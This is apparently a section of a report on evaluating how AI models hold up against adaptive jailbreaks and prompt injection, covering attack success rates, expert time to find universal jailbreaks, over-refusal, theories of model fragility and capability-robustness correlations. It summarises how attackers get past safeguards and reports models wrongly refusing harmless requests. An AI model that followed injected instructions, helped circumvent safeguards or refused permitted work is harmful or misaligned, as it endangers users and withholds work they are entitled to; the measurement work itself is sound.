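An *adaptive attacker* changes method after seeing how the target responds. A fixed test covers a tiny part of what such an attacker could write. Suppose one in every 1,000 possible attacks would work on a model. A random list of 500 attacks would have a 61% chance of containing none that work, in which case the model would get a perfect score. An attacker who kept trying new attacks at random would need 1,000 tries on average to succeed, and one who learned from the responses would probably need fewer.

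Real lists of test attacks are less informative than random ones, because developers can see published attacks and train their models to resist them. A defence may block every attack on the list but fail against similar ones. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers who adapted to each defence beat 12 recently published defences, with success rates above 90%. The original tests of those defences had found success rates close to zero, but they had mostly used fixed sets of attacks or weak automated methods that weren't adapted to the defence.

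Results also depend on the age and origin of the attacks. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak test by instructing attacker models to break its earlier models, so those models do badly on it by design, which explains some of Astra's apparent gain. To check whether Astra had merely learned the attacks it trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It has also retired two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

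The arena's saved attacks have a similar bias in the other direction. Most first succeeded against models that were easy to beat, and these rarely worked on stronger ones. Opus 4.5 failed against 2.5% of the collection, or about 67 attacks. Only 44 attacks (1.6%) had originally beaten Opus 4.5, but at least half of them worked on it again, making up about a third or more of its failures. Opus 4.5 would have scored worse if Gray Swan had collected more attacks on it and fewer on Qwen. The 44 attacks were also unusually effective, succeeding between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model.

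Fixed tests are still useful because every model faces the same attacks, and a developer can easily rerun them after an update to see whether an old weakness has come back, as OpenAI does. Adaptive tests are harder to repeat because their results depend on who the attackers are and how much time they have. A weak adaptive attacker can also fail to break a vulnerable model.

OpenAI therefore runs both kinds. In its adaptive jailbreak test, automated attackers converse with the model and adjust to its answers. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is the same standard as pass^k, except that the attacker can use one attempt to prepare the next.

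CAISI argues that security tests must keep changing because attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to particular targets. It considers competitions especially useful for testing models that are getting better at resisting known, fixed attacks. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold their competition every quarter with new scenarios, which keeps the test hard but makes results difficult to compare between quarters.

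### Expert time

The number of attempts is a poor measure of resistance when an attacker spends most of the time thinking. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead gives the working time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests to the same system. The experts tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. They broke the earlier system in 10 minutes, but needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the later one.

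Experts eventually jailbroke both systems, and the Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, covering models released up to October 2025. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given. Expert time therefore measures how long safeguards delay a capable attacker, and novices would probably need far longer than seven hours.

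Part of the 40-fold rise arose because the earlier system had a vulnerability that was already public, while the later one required a new jailbreak. The expert took 10 minutes to find and apply the known vulnerability, but that figure excludes the time somebody had spent discovering it. If someone publishes the new jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only a few minutes, until the company fixes the weakness.

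Most of the work in using a universal jailbreak is finding it, which an attacker only has to do once. An attacker who spends seven hours finding one and then uses it for 100 harmful requests has spent about four minutes per request on average. Companies can limit this reuse by detecting the jailbreak quickly or banning the account, but a test that stops timing at the first success doesn't measure how well they do either.

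The improvement also does not extend to everything. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas, and the Institute often found it much easier to break the same system's safeguards on other subjects. Systems sometimes answered harmful requests without any jailbreak. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, face a harder problem because users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any filters.

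### Attacker computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort by the computation an automated attack uses. They count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for every token it processes:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Some tests measure how much computation an attack needs. The total includes running the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the model that judges the answers. A plot then shows the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average computation per request. One summary figure is the computation needed for half the requests to succeed.

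One study tested three automated attacks on ten small open models, with at most ten steps per request. All three succeeded on every request against a version of the Tulu 3 model that had no safety training, so the success rate alone couldn't distinguish them. But the attack that used the least compute needed 9.2 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests, while the one that used the most needed 59.3 trillion. The compute required also varied with the subject of the request, by up to about five times within one model.

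A model can be stronger against one attack and weaker against another. The researchers compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training:

| Attack | Success, original | Success, safety-trained | Operations to 50%, original | Operations to 50%, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 86% | 83% | 21.2 trillion | 24.5 trillion |
| Intermediate | 98% | 75% | 31.3 trillion | 44.8 trillion |
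| Most expensive | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 trillion |

Testing with only the intermediate attack would suggest that safety training helped a good deal, while testing with only the most demanding attack would suggest that it did harm. For an attacker who can choose among all three, the least demanding attack is arguably the most relevant, and it shows little difference between the models. The most demanding attack also needs access to the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it directly on a closed system.

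Computation has drawbacks as a measure of effort. The formula assigns more effort to attacking a larger model simply because the model takes more computation to run, even if the same number of attempts would break it. Someone who attacks a commercial service pays the company's price rather than paying for computation directly, and also risks losing the account. An attacker may also avoid much of the computation by preparing the attack on one model and using it on another, which worked for 15% of requests in the one transfer test in the main results.

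The absolute totals may be unreliable. By the paper's formula, one step of the most compute-intensive attack on an eight-billion-parameter model should take roughly 200 trillion operations, more than three times the 59.3 trillion the paper reports for reaching 50%. The comparison between attacks is probably more reliable, because the formula gives a ratio similar to the reported one for the attacks that use the most and least compute.

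### The newest results

In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showed that attackers could still get past the safeguards of the newest models. A single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November. For biological weapons, the chances were 2.9% and 6.2%.

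Gray Swan held a competition from 16 to 27 November that covered 24 models. Attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. The spread in success rates is about as wide as in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, but the two competitions had different models, tasks and participants, so their results can't show whether attacks have become easier or harder overall.

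What counts as an attempt can differ even within one company's results. One set of competition totals in the tracker counts each message from a participant, whereas the arena counted whole conversations. A participant who breaks a model with the tenth message of one conversation has a success rate of 10% by the first method and 100% by the second. The same totals show that skill is unevenly spread, as only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever broke a model.

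Gray Swan also sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that attacks remain a serious problem. Several companies whose models it ranks helped sponsor the arena, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper. Participants can't see the models' names, which reduces the room for favouritism. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private, which stops developers from training on them but makes the scores harder for outsiders to check.

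### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A low attack success rate is desirable only if the system still does its job. A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing all requests, and an agent can avoid obeying instructions hidden in its emails by ignoring the emails. The arena's judges checked only for the harmful action and what the agent told the user, so an agent that did no work would have had an attack success rate of 0%. Testers therefore also need to measure wrongful refusals, or *over-refusal*.

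Even a low rate of over-refusal can affect many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and 100 of them are attacks. A filter that stops 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests will stop 99 attacks and block 9,999 harmless requests. Halving the number of successful attacks would prevent about one every two days, while halving the wrongful refusals would let through about 5,000 more harmless requests a day. Which improvement is worth more depends on how much damage one attack can do.

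Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tests, but also refused harmless requests more often. It also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so improving one doesn't always worsen the other.

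Safeguards outside the model can be adjusted after release. When Claude Fable 5 came out, the blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a very broad range of biology questions went to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a later update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced these false alarms. Loosening a filter may also let more attacks through, so a tester would need the attack success rate before and after such a change to judge it.

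OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that it has flagged as high-risk, so most people face fewer refusals. People whose accounts OpenAI has flagged by mistake face more, but a single over-refusal rate for all users would barely reflect this.

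## Why can an accurate model be fragile?

A model can be accurate by combining many weak clues, but an attacker may be able to make all of them misleading at once. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that in some conditions this forces a choice between robustness and accuracy on unaltered inputs.

In a simplified version of their example, a classifier predicts a label that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. Each of 100 weak features is a noisy number with a mean of 0.3 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 62% of the time. But averaging all 100 reduces the standard deviation to 0.1, so the mean is three standard deviations from zero, and the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

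An attacker then moves every feature by 0.6 against the label. The weak features now have a mean of 0.3 in the wrong direction, so their average is right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature shrinks from 1 to 0.4 but keeps its sign, so it is still right 95% of the time.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Each feature moved 0.6 against the label | Each feature moved 0.6 in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
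| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.5% |
| Best combination of all 101 | 99.95% | 0.6% | 99.8% |

Random movements of the same size do almost no harm because they mostly cancel out. A movement of 0.6 is large compared with a strong feature of 1, but the attacker can use smaller movements when there are more weak features. With 10,000 weak features that each have a mean of 0.03, moving each by 0.06 does the same damage.

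### What the theorem says

In the general version, the strong feature matches the label with probability p, the weak features have a mean of η in the label's direction, and the attacker can move each feature by at least 2η. Any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has an accuracy under attack of at most

p/(1 − p) × δ

When p is 95%, accuracy under attack is at most 19δ, where δ is the error rate on clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore can't exceed 19% under attack, and one with 96% can't exceed 76%.

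The figure of 19 comes from inputs on which the strong and weak features disagree. Suppose the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. In clean data, this happens when the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time. Under attack, it happens when the label is +1 and the strong feature is right, which is 95% of the time. The classifier can't distinguish these cases, so for each point of clean accuracy it loses by relying on the strong feature, it can gain up to 19 points under attack. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict is in the data themselves.

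The theorem assumes independent weak features with bell-curve noise, a strong feature that is sometimes wrong, and an attacker who can reverse all the weak features. Real data are messier, but Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar tradeoff in simple classifiers of handwritten digits. As they let a classifier use more of the weakly predictive features, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

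Language models may not face the same trade-off. Someone attacking a language model can change or add whole words, but can't change thousands of independent numbers by a small amount each. People can also usually understand a paraphrase and ignore an order in a stranger's email, so a solution that is both accurate and robust seems to exist for many language tasks, though training may not find it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a setting in which some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate and fragile.

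### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues argue that real photographs contain something like the weak features. These *non-robust features* are patterns that help predict the label, but people don't notice them and a tiny alteration can reverse them. Formally, a feature f is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, where x is the input and y is its label. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker alters every input in the most harmful way allowed.

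For their main experiment, they altered CIFAR-10 photographs so slightly that people would see no difference, but a standard classifier mistook each one for something else. They then relabelled each photograph with the mistaken class, so a person might see a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these photographs alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

The new classifier scored 63.3% when the researchers had picked the wrong labels at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original photographs. It scored 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful. The lower score is the better evidence, because random labels can still match the visible content a little, which helps the classifier, while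 with fixed wrong labels everything visible points to the wrong answer.

This account explains why an image altered to fool one classifier often fools another. If both classifiers learned the same patterns from similar data, reversing those patterns misleads both. The account also predicts failures under ordinary shift, when pictures from a new source lack a pattern that the classifier relied on. A score near 10% on the relabelled photographs would have been strong evidence against it.

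This explanation probably doesn't cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran made altered pictures from which a new classifier can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are truly useful features.

Language models can learn similar shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2, an open model, further on facts about people, places, organisations and creative works, using a distinctive sentence pattern for each type of fact. The largest version completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% in the pattern of another type of fact. When the researchers swapped in antonyms that changed the meaning of the usual sentence but kept its grammar, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time.

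The researchers built the link between grammar and subject into the training data, so their result shows that a model can learn such a shortcut, but not how often models do. Their checks on existing models gave mixed results. On a sentiment test with synonyms substituted, a borrowed grammatical pattern cut OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 85% to 48% but left Llama-4-Maverick's unchanged at a poor 33%.

This shortcut also doesn't explain why the household agent from the first section failed. The OLMo-2 models handled synonyms well as long as the grammar stayed the same, but the agent failed on "put a novel in the end table", which has the same grammar as the original instruction.

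### Concepts that share internal dimensions

The interference account attributes the weakness to the network rather than the data. A neural network converts its input into a list of numbers and, on a common view, represents each concept as a direction in the space those numbers define. It can store more concepts than it has dimensions if the directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. This overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one concept slightly activates others.

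If aᵢ is how strongly concept i is active and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1, the network's reading of concept j is

aⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other concept i

Suppose "cat" overlaps with 50 other concepts by 0.1 each. An ordinary photograph fully activates two of them, which adds 0.2 to the reading for "cat", and the network can learn to ignore that much. An attacker can instead activate all 50 at a strength of just 0.2. As with the weak features, these small changes all push in the same direction, and together they add 1.0 to the reading, as much as a real cat would.

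*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested this in small networks with controlled overlap. When classes had to share dimensions, attacks worked and closely matched the direction the geometry predicted (a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored 0). Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement of concepts, and 5% of the time when it left the arrangement free.

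When each class had its own dimension, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. But every input in this artificial task was real evidence for some class, so the data contained no misleading patterns to exploit. The result shows that removing overlap removes this weakness, but not whether it would remove the one that Ilyas and colleagues describe. Overlap also isn't necessary for fragility, since the average of 100 weak features fails without overlap. Stevinson and colleagues say only that it is sufficient.

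In image classifiers, the evidence that overlap between classes explains attacks is strongest when the network is most compressed. When the network had to represent CIFAR-10's ten classes in two dimensions, the correlation between the predicted and actual pattern of attack was 0.89, but accuracy on unattacked images was only 59%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap between classes therefore explained little about attacks on the more accurate classifier, although overlap elsewhere in the network might explain more.

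Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that toy models were generally more vulnerable to attacks when their concepts overlapped more, and that training against attacks reduced the overlap. However, vulnerability dipped when the network arranged its concepts in opposite pairs. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether more robust versions had less overlap, and they had to measure the overlap indirectly.

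Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelled photographs. In their view, the alterations activate mixtures of concepts that are useful in themselves, so a new classifier can learn from them. Separating the two explanations would require giving a network more room while keeping its data and its set of concepts the same. If the network became no harder to attack, that would be evidence against interference. Gorton and Lewis could not control overlap directly in a real model, and building a larger one may not reduce it, because a larger network may also store more concepts.

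Interference should mainly cause failures under attack, though it might also cause problems on unfamiliar tasks that combine concepts rarely seen together. An ordinary paraphrase should do little harm because it activates much the same concepts as the original. Both studies used toy networks and image classifiers, so we can still only guess how far this explanation applies to language models.

### How common the text is

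Another explanation is based on language models' initial training, in which they learn to predict the next word of internet text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that such a model should do better when the task, its input or its correct answer is common, even if the task has a single right answer regardless of how common these are.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. In one, the model had to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely series of words. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. GPT-4 also had trouble with rare tasks. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula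 for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

The wrong answers fit the explanation. A message that should have read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" came out as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent but poorly decoded.

The effect was smaller, but still present, in a model trained to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder. It scored 100% on acronyms made from the first letters of words and 99.9% on the rarer task of using the second letters, but the rarer task took far more tokens. A high score can therefore hide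 the fact that a model finds rare tasks harder. These models are old, and the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but comparing token use would still be worthwhile.

(A separate cipher test, *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), also found that models did better with English words than with nonsense ones.)

The same account predicts that paraphrases in rarer words should do harm. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite school mathematics problems in common and rare words, and kept only those that three annotators agreed had the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% of the problems in common words and 63.6% in rare ones, and two other models also lost about eight points. However, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to use "less common, more complex words" in one version and simpler words in the other, so the rare versions may have been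 harder to read for reasons besides rarity.

The Llama-2 models that Cao and colleagues tested had almost none of their worst prompts in common. If rarity were the main reason that paraphrases lower performance, models trained on similar text should do badly on the same ones. Some of the disagreement is probably chance, since the worst of eleven wordings is easy to misidentify, but rarity still seems unlikely to explain most of the worst cases. It is better at explaining average losses on odd wording and unfamiliar tasks. It does little to explain why an injected instruction such as "forward this message to the finance team" works, since that is ordinary English.

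### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is possible because a standard language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. A word enters the network as the same list of numbers whatever its source, so the model has to infer from context which instructions to follow.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no defence inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection. Part of their argument concerns how well anyone could tell from the model's internal representations whether text is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

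½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions never overlap. If TV is 0.98, even the best possible guess is wrong 1% of the time.

The overlap is certain for single words, because "the" appears in both instructions and emails. But a model acts on representations that depend on the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume some overlap between these without proving it. The argument also doesn't establish how often attacks would succeed, so an imperfect defence could still fail very rarely. And it doesn't apply to systems that enforce the separation by other means, such as by having another program decide which tools the agent may use.

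*ASIDE*, a method for marking data inside the network, provides a more direct test. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotated the numbers for every word that arrived as data, so that the same word looked different in an instruction and in an email. They trained models with and without the rotation on the same ordinary examples, none of which contained attacks. The models without it had markers around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which. Average attack success rates on four tests of indirect injection were:

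| Test | Markers and prompt only | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 36% |

The rotation helped on every test, which supports the idea that mixing instructions with data causes some of the failures. But many attacks still worked, so information about where text came from isn't enough if a model hasn't learned to use it. The tests used small models and fixed attacks, and an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

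Models may instead learn something that resembles a non-robust feature. In *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025), Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to follow the developer's text and treat the user's text as data. The trained model resisted many attacks, but its output barely changed when the researchers swapped the two texts. It had learned to follow certain kinds of task wherever they appeared. After the researchers corrected for that, they found it was relying on position and following whatever came first. On one test, its success rate fell from 100% to below 50% when harmless general sentences came before the developer's main instruction. Both shortcuts had worked in training because the kind of task and its position usually indicated whether the text came from the developer or the user.

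The one-stream account predicts injection and little else. Separating the sources wouldn't help an agent understand "cackleberry", and it wouldn't stop a jailbreak, because a jailbreak comes from the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that separation wouldn't stop every attack through data either, because an agent that ignores planted instructions can still act on false information planted in the data. The account would look wrong if agents with strictly enforced separation obeyed planted instructions as often as agents without it.

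### Do ordinary shift and attack share a cause?

In the example at the start of this section, suppose the weak features come from one hospital's scanner and have no connection with the label at a new hospital. A classifier that averages them falls from 99.9% accuracy to 50% there without any attacker, while the strong feature still gives 95%. Reliance on the weak features causes both this failure and the failure under attack. However, an attacker needs only a small change to the input in a chosen direction, while ordinary variation does serious harm only if many weak features change together.

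*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues that adversarial examples follow from the errors classifiers make on randomly noisy images. Image classifiers trained on noisy pictures still misclassified some noisy versions of most test images. If random noise occasionally causes an error, there must be a misclassified image close to the original that an attacker could find.

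Yet adversarial errors can look quite different from ordinary ones. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial visual task with a known boundary between the classes. With almost unlimited training data, ordinary errors clustered near that boundary, on pictures that people also found difficult. Attackers could produce errors almost anywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When the researchers limited attackers to pictures that the task could naturally have produced, 90% of these errors disappeared, and the rest resembled ordinary ones.

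*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that training image classifiers against attacks could make ordinary shift more damaging, which suggests that the two kinds of failure don't have a single cause. The training pushed classifiers to use more of the incidental clues in an image, such as backgrounds, because an attacker then has to spread a limited amount of alteration over more features. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), however, reports that such alterations can improve robustness to shift under some conditions, depending on the data.

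Failures under shift and under attack therefore share one cause, reliance on clues that tend to accompany the right answer, but each also has other causes. For language models, the overlap may be small. Training the household agent on more synonyms would probably help it find the "novel", but would not teach it to ignore an instruction in someone else's email.

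## Do more capable models hold up better?

In most studies that compare capability and robustness, more capable language models are somewhat more robust. But the link is usually weak, and most of these studies cover only 10 to 20 models, which is too few to tell a moderate correlation from none. A correlation also can't show that capability itself helps, because the companies with the best models may also spend the most on defending them.

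### How to put capability into one number

The simplest measure of capability is a model's score on one hard test, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined many tests instead. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on test j, its general capability score is

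gᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

The weights w spread the models' values of g as widely as possible, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. This makes g the first principal component of the test scores. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at coding and general knowledge, all the weights are positive and g works like a weighted average. A test that correlates little with the others gets a weight near zero.

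Ren and colleagues then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by g. They were looking for "safetywashing", in which a developer presents ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. Across dozens of models, scores on older tests with fixed sets of altered text correlated strongly with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks did not. Those models are now outdated, but newer studies also find this difference between fixed changes and determined attackers.

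### The correlations so far

UK AISI compared models' GPQA scores with their resistance to attacks from Gray Swan's first Agent Red Teaming competition and reported an R² of 0.097, equivalent to a correlation of 0.31 in size. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the competition's paper, describes a "non-negligible" tendency for more capable models to be less vulnerable, but with too many exceptions to rely on.

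The 0.097 figure is probably based on 19 models. The competition included 22, some of them unreleased at the time, but the benchmark that Gray Swan built from the competition's attacks covers 19.

Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of the same size in Gray Swan's later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The match is a coincidence, since the attacks and nearly all the models were different. Xu and colleagues gave ten agents faulty inputs and compared their relative losses with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a published index that combines several tests. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) had small models learn a task from examples in the prompt and measured how many of the examples could be wrong before accuracy fell too far.

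In the table below, a positive number means that more capable models were more robust.

| Study | Measure of capability | Measure of robustness or consistency | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Combined score on many tests | Older tests with altered text | Dozens | High |
| Ren and colleagues | Combined score on many tests | Resistance to jailbreaks | Dozens | Low |
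| UK AISI | GPQA | Resistance to saved competition attacks | Probably 19 | 0.31 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | GPQA Diamond | Resistance to injections in the arena | 13 | 0.31 (p = 0.3) |
| Xu and colleagues | Artificial Analysis index | Share of score kept with faulty inputs | 10 | Weakly positive, not significant |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Accuracy on GAIA | Same outcome on repeated runs | 15 | About 0.3 |
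| Rabanser and colleagues | Accuracy on GAIA | Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 15 | About 0.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy with correct examples | Share of wrong examples tolerated | 21 | 0.90 |

The scores that Xu and colleagues published can also be used to compare an agent's clean score on a benchmark with the share of that score it keeps when its inputs are faulty, though they don't emphasise this comparison. The rank correlation between the two is about −0.1 on the professional tasks of APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, where agents use several software applications, it is about 0.77, which is unlikely to be chance even with ten models. Noise can't easily explain the Toolathlon result, because an agent whose clean score is high by luck appears to lose more of it under faulty inputs, which lowers the correlation. One possible reason is that Toolathlon is hard, so an agent that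 can barely complete a task is likely to fail when it meets an extra problem, while a stronger agent can work around it.

Skill at a particular kind of task may predict robustness on that task better than a general index does, but the contrast with APEX-Agents shows that it doesn't always.

### What a correlation of 0.31 can establish

To find the uncertainty in a correlation r measured on n models, statisticians convert it to a scale on which errors follow a bell curve:

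z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

A correlation of 0.31 across 19 models has a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.67. This comes from a Fisher's z of 0.32 with a standard error of 0.25, which gives an interval for z from −0.17 to 0.81. With 20 models, the interval for the correlation would be −0.15 to 0.66. With the arena's 13 models, it is wider, from −0.29 to 0.74.

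The first result is therefore compatible with no correlation, a slightly negative one or a fairly strong positive one. A study would need about 40 models for a correlation of 0.31 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Combining the two competitions again gives a correlation of 0.31, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.61. This calculation treats the competitions as independent, which is nearly right, although Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both.

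UK AISI cautiously concludes that gains in capability "do not reliably translate to stronger safeguards". This conclusion is well supported. If the correlation is 0.31 and both scores follow bell curves, the more capable of two randomly chosen models will also be the more robust one about 60% of the time. Even at the top of the interval, 0.67, the figure would be only 73%. A buyer who relied on capability scores alone would often choose the less robust model. But this doesn't show that capability and robustness are independent, since failing to detect a relationship in 19 models is weak evidence that none exists.

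### Why the true link could be stronger or weaker

Both competitions tested mainly leading models, and a correlation shrinks when everyone in the sample is similar. If the correlation across all models is ρ, and the sample's capability scores are u times as spread out, the expected correlation in the sample is

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

A true correlation of 0.6 would therefore appear as 0.35 in a group half as spread out. The smaller number is the right one for choosing between today's leading models, because they all fall within the narrow range, but anyone asking whether a much stronger model would be safer than today's should allow for that narrowness.

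Noisy measurements also weaken observed correlations. If half the variation in a robustness score is due to chance, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about 0.42. This probably affects the results of Xu and colleagues, who used only 25 tasks per benchmark.

The capability scores may overstate what the attacked models could do. Dziemian and colleagues ran most of the models with reasoning switched off, but took most of their GPQA Diamond scores from Epoch AI, which may have tested the same models with reasoning on.

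The choice of attacks also biases the results in two ways, with opposite effects. For the benchmark behind the 0.31, Gray Swan sampled up to five successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so every model in the competition faced some attacks that had already beaten it. This makes strong and weak models look more alike. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini joined only at the benchmark stage, so none of the attacks had been developed against them. These newer models therefore look better than they would against attackers targeting them.

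#### Developers' spending on defence

Unequal spending on safeguards is a bigger obstacle to working out whether capability improves robustness. UK AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources developers put into them. A rich company might train the most capable model and also pay for the best defences, which would produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for robustness. A company that released a very capable model in a hurry would push the correlation the other way.

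Comparisons between similarly capable models suggest that robustness also depends heavily on something besides capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attackers in the arena succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that success rates on the benchmark of saved attacks also differed greatly between o3-mini and o4-mini, which have comparable capabilities. GPT-4.5, which the paper describes as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, was not proportionally more robust. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index, but Xu and colleagues found that accidental faults lowered Pro's score on APEX-Agents by 4.4% and Flash's by 46.6%.

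Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences in spending. In the arena, the attack success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest. This suggests that capability may help, but the comparison covers only three models, and Anthropic may have put more work into defending its flagship. Successive models are hard to compare for the same reason. As described earlier, GPT-6 Astra is both more capable and more resistant to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI also trains its models against an automated attacker.

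### Where larger models do better

The benefits of scale are clearest in image classifiers. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 classifiers on six kinds of altered picture, including photographs overlaid with patterned masks, pictures with random disturbances, and drawings or other artistic versions of familiar objects. They measured how often each model got an altered picture wrong after classifying the original correctly, so a higher starting score alone couldn't make a model look robust.

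A model ten times as large had a failure rate about 13.4 percentage points lower. Ten times as much training data went with a drop of only 3.2 points:

failure rate = 55.5 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

By this formula, going from 1.2 million training images to 22 billion cuts the failure rate from about 36% to 23%, roughly the same benefit as making the model ten times larger. The effects of data and model size are hard to separate because larger models also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59).

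Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection and failed on 10.3% of the altered pictures. Two SigLIP models almost matched it, but they used about 155 times as much training data.

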